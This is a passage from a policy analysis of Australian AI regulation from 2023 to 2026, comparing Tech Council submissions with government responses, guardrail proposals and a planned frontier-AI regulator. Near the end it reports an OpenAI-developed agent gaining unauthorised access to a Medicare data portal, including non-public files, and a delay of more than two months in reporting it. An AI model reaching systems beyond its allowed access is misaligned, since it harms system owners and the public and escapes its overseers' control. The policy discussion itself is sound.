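McCalman and colleagues agreed with the Tech Council about ordinary uses of AI but disagreed about the most capable models. A face recognition system does one task, so rules about its use can cover its risks. A frontier model can do many things, including some its developer did not plan. New abilities appear as developers train these models with more computing power, and testers may not find them all before release. The institute cited research that found language models could already help someone make chemical weapons.

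Rules organised by use are poorly suited to the danger that someone will use an AI model to make a chemical weapon. Sector regulators supervise organisations such as hospitals and banks, but none supervises such a person. The criminal law applies to him, but he would already have the model by the time he broke the law.

McCalman and colleagues wanted developers to show that a frontier model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. But they also argued that nobody can guarantee finding every dangerous ability, which would mean that no developer could fully meet this burden. They did not resolve this difficulty, and a workable law would have to set an acceptable level of risk. They also accepted that Australia could not manage the problem alone, and recommended international standards with national enforcement.

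The Tech Council came closest to this when it called for clearer responsibility along the supply chain. That would help with the recruitment tool. As Weatherall and colleagues pointed out, the developer of the underlying model may be the only company able to fix a bias in it, yet have no contract with the people affected and perhaps no legal duty to them. But clearer liability would not necessarily stop the release of a dangerous model.

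In January 2024 the Australian Government recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that gap analyses come before any new AI rules. A gap analysis works best on harms that someone can already describe. The Gradient Institute (2025) complained that the commission's recommendations on AI were "not about AI". It argued that the approach could work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but neglected how general-purpose and unpredictable advanced AI is.

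If people keep finding dangerous abilities in released models that developers' tests missed, and no existing regulator could have acted, then rules about use are not enough. Whether an Australian rule would change what a developer in California does is a separate question, and a developer's response to the first binding rule would be better evidence on that than any forecast.

### An adviser or a regulator

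Supporters of an AI Commissioner had two different roles in mind. Davis and colleagues proposed a commissioner who would advise government, regulators and business, watch for new risks and help coordinate policy. They were reviving a 2021 Human Rights Commission recommendation that two of them had been responsible for. Their commissioner looks much like the Tech Council's expert body, but would be permanent and set up by statute, while the council's body could be temporary.

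CHOICE wanted a commissioner with enforcement powers, who would investigate companies, seek civil and criminal penalties, and receive impact assessments for high-risk systems, with details on a public register. The commissioner could also intervene temporarily against a harmful product, as the corporate regulator can with financial products. CHOICE suggested that the commissioner could be part of the competition regulator, which would partly address the Tech Council's worry about isolated expertise.

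Weatherall and colleagues warned that advisory bodies can create the appearance of "doing something" without the power to change much. They recommended a central function with technical expertise and real authority and, for the government's own systems, a body attached to a powerful ministry.

The rejected job applicant might have to choose between the Human Rights Commission, the Fair Work Commission and the privacy regulator. CHOICE's proposed digital ombudsman would at least give her one place to start. An expert adviser could help any of these agencies interpret a bias test, but could not make the vendor hand one over. Parliament could give an existing agency the power to demand the test, so the recruitment example is only a modest argument for a new regulator. The argument is stronger for frontier models, whose developers have no obvious regulator in Australia.

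Case files would show which kind of body Australia needs. If agencies had good advice but still could not get the records they asked for, they need more powers. If they had the powers but seldom used them, the reason may be money or priorities, and a new regulator could easily have the same problem.

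## The government's January 2024 response and its later decisions

On 17 January 2024 the Australian Government published its interim response to the consultation. The government accepted much of what the Tech Council had recommended, but found that existing law did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It began to consider binding duties for high-risk uses and left open whether to put them in amended laws or a new Act.

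### What the government heard

Almost all submitters wanted the government to act on AI's harms. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm, but disagreed about the form of the law. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act like those being developed in the European Union, Canada and South Korea, though adapted to Australia.

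This is a fair account of the Tech Council's position, which combined guidance with targeted reform, but it fits some other respondents less well. The national research centre on automated decision-making, for example, wanted new preventive duties but was wary of a law about AI. Submissions are also a poor guide to public opinion, since people tend to write when they have strong views or money at stake. About a fifth of submissions came from individuals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also heard from 345 people at online town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

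In its account of the submissions, the government quoted UNICEF and Insurtech Australia by name. It credited the research centre for a diagram of how harms arise at each stage of an AI system's life, from data collection to output. It did not name the Tech Council there, but it did not name hundreds of other respondents either.

Respondents agreed on a risk-based approach but disagreed about who should assess the risk. Some said Australia had no suitable legislation or regulator for such a scheme.

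The submissions identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarification. For instance, it was unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading conduct under consumer law. The number of frameworks supports the council's claim that existing law already applies widely to AI, but it also shows that targeted reform could involve a lot of work.

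### The finding on existing law

The government concluded that Australia's regulatory framework did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, particularly those from frontier models and from high-risk uses in "legitimate" settings. Such settings include a hospital using a diagnostic tool or an employer using screening software, but not a scam, which is already illegal with or without AI.

The government's firmest finding was that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms. It said only that more work was needed on remedies. Like the council's academic critics, it pointed to AI's speed and scale, but it went further and concluded that these might make a response specific to AI necessary.

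The government was less definite about what it would do. It wrote in one place that it would consider mandatory safeguards, and in another that it would consider whether they were appropriate. It formally committed to "consider and consult on the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails. Its finding also varied in certainty, since early in the document it wrote only that the framework "likely" fell short.

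The possible guardrails covered testing, transparency and accountability. A company might have to test a system before and after release, perhaps with independent experts. It might also have to publish information about the system's limitations and training data, and make a particular person responsible for safety. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the media release that accompanied the response, Husic added possible forms of certification.

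These duties would have affected some companies much more than others, because the government intended to use existing requirements where a high-risk field already had mandatory guardrails. A melanoma app regulated by the Therapeutic Goods Administration might have faced few new rules. The vendor of a recruitment tool, which had no specialist regulator, could have faced its first explicit duty to test for bias.

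The council wanted lawmakers to amend particular laws where they failed. The government had started to consider a common set of preventive duties, which could apply even in fields where nobody had yet shown that a law had failed.

### The recommendations and the response compared

The table sets the council's recommendations, from its federal submission and its later one to New South Wales, against the interim response.

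| Subject | Tech Council in 2023 | Interim response | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A risk-based approach, with regulators focused on higher-risk uses | A risk-based framework as a guiding principle | Close |
| Low-risk uses | No heavy process for small, controlled experiments | Low-risk uses to continue largely unimpeded | Close |
| Sector rules | Rely on existing regulators and their laws | Use existing requirements where a high-risk field already has mandatory guardrails | Close |
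| Reform of existing law | Targeted review and reform of genuine gaps | Continue reforms such as privacy, and consider more | Close |
| International standards | Use them for the detail of good practice | Help develop them and keep Australian rules compatible with other countries' | Close |
| Copyright | More detailed consultation on reform | Continue research and consultation | Close on process |
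| Expert advice | A body to help regulators and coordinate their work | A temporary group to advise the department on guardrails | Partial |
| Adequacy of existing law | A sound base with "important gaps" | Does not sufficiently address AI's risks | Divergent |
| Preventive duties | Existing sector rules and companies' own risk assessments | Mandatory guardrails under consideration | Divergent |
| AI Act | Opposed | Undecided | Open |
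| Single AI regulator | Opposed | No commitment either way | Open |

The government's response only partly matches the submission on expert advice, because the government's expert group would help develop new duties rather than help regulators apply existing law. The government said it might consider a permanent advisory body later.

Technology neutrality, which was central to the council's argument, does not appear among the government's five guiding principles. The government promised to be:

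- risk-based
- balanced and proportionate
- collaborative and transparent
- a trusted international partner
- attentive to people and communities first

The government's response recorded only that "some" respondents had asked for technology-neutral or outcomes-focused rules. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* nevertheless told the law firm's clients to expect a "technology-neutral" approach. That went further than the principles, and it fits poorly with the guardrails, which would apply to AI but not to older software.

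### Agreement and influence

The close matches are poor evidence that the Tech Council persuaded anyone. The department had put forward a risk-based approach in its discussion paper before the council wrote its submission. Many other respondents asked for an advisory body, and many gave examples of low-risk uses that should be exempt from new rules. The Human Technology Institute shared even the council's interest in the New South Wales assurance framework.

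Better evidence of the council's influence would be an unusual request that the government then adopted in recognisable form, or records of officials changing a draft after meeting the council. A comparison of the published documents shows neither on the legal questions.

In September 2024 the department cited the council's economic forecast in its proposals paper on mandatory guardrails. It used the range from the council's report with Microsoft to show what Australia could gain from AI, but did not say that the figures were annual ones for 2030. The paper argued for more regulation than the council had wanted in 2023.

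### Pounder's reaction in January 2024

Kate Pounder, still the council's chief executive, welcomed the interim response. According to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, she called it "the best way to balance innovation" with safe and responsible development and said that clarity about the government's approach would help businesses plan their investments.

She had a reservation about who would write the rules. She told SmartCompany that health experts should help decide how to test medical products, "perhaps not just setting it through a general standard". She suggested that new laws might not be necessary where the present system worked. She also asked for people with industry experience on the expert group and urged the government to go ahead with the AI investment plan it was considering. She pointed out that the United States had included measures to encourage innovation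 in its 2023 executive order on AI.

The Human Technology Institute welcomed the same document for nearly the opposite reason, praising the government for recognising that existing laws were inadequate to protect Australians (UTS, 2024). Both reactions were reasonable, since the government had accepted the critics' view of the problem without ruling out the council's preferred solution.

David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, called the response "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road" and complained that it had no timetable. The criticism was fair, because the government had spent seven months on the question and still had not decided which kind of law it wanted.

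### The choice of law, 2024 to 2025

The department returned to the choice on 5 September 2024, when it published ten proposed guardrails and three ways to make them binding. Parliament could add them to existing regulatory frameworks one field at a time, pass framework legislation and amend other Acts to fit it, or pass an AI Act for the whole economy.

The department now criticised existing law more bluntly, calling it "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. All three options included mandatory duties, so a respondent who wanted existing law left unchanged would have had to reject them all. One guardrail would have required companies to share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain, which would have helped close a gap the Tech Council had conceded.

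In *TCA Summary*, a note for its members, the Tech Council of Australia welcomed the paper and favoured options that used "the expertise of well-established regulators". It wanted to know whether companies would assess their own risk and how enforcement would work. Its formal submission again opposed an overarching AI Act and a single regulator. Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, quoted both the council's objection that a new regulator would take time and money to set up and its earlier worry about isolated expertise. Atlassian and the four largest banks also opposed a standalone Act, while human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions supported one.

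The government then moved towards the council's position. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to postpone mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified specific gaps in existing law (Particle News, *Australia seeks feedback on Productivity Commission's AI recommendations*). The Human Technology Institute replied that AI's risks should be modelled as rigorously as its benefits, and noted that online scams, which AI was making worse, had cost Australians $2 billion in 2024 (UTS 2025).

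The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the ten mandatory guardrails or an AI Act. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources instead promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". In its March reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) kept existing laws as the foundation for managing AI risks. This was close to the council's 2023 recommendations, although the Productivity Commission's advice is at least as plausible an explanation for the change as the council's lobbying.

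### The Medicare breach and the November 2026 proposal

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described this as a significant change of direction. The first announcement dealt mainly with the power and water used by large data centres. It also included a promise that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control, a setback for technology companies that wanted a broad copyright exception. Albanese said in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* that he expected the standards to become law early in 2027.

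By then an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, had already gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal that publishes data about the public health insurance scheme. The agent, developed by OpenAI, breached the portal on 18 June, but the government did not learn of this until September. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the agent reached public and non-public files but obtained no personal details. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

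On 10 November the government proposed binding safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a dedicated regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and ongoing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments.

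The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One was to consider changing criminal law, including by creating an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. Existing computer crime laws may not cover a case where nobody told the agent to break in.

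The proposal departs from the Tech Council's 2023 advice by creating an AI regulator and placing AI-specific duties on developers before harm occurs. It applies where the council's reliance on sector regulators was weakest, since no health regulator supervises the company that built the agent, even though the Medicare portal belongs to the health system. A notification duty would also have directly addressed OpenAI's delay of more than two months in reporting the breach.

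The plan is much narrower than the AI Act that consumer advocates wanted. For example, it would give employers no new duty to test recruitment software for bias. The government still relies mainly on general and sector-specific law for such uses, and in 2026 it was pursuing further reforms to privacy and consumer law. Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, said the debate about frontier models had drawn attention away from the AI that businesses and agencies already use (Sugue, 2026, *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI*). She welcomed the plan, as did executives at the security company Fortinet. A news search found no response from the Tech Council, though it may have made one.

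As of 20 November 2026, the proposal was not law. The government planned to consult further before drafting the legislation, and it had not set the size of the penalties or a timetable for the new duties. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reports that the duties are part of the same AI standards legislation that Albanese had expected to pass in early 2027.
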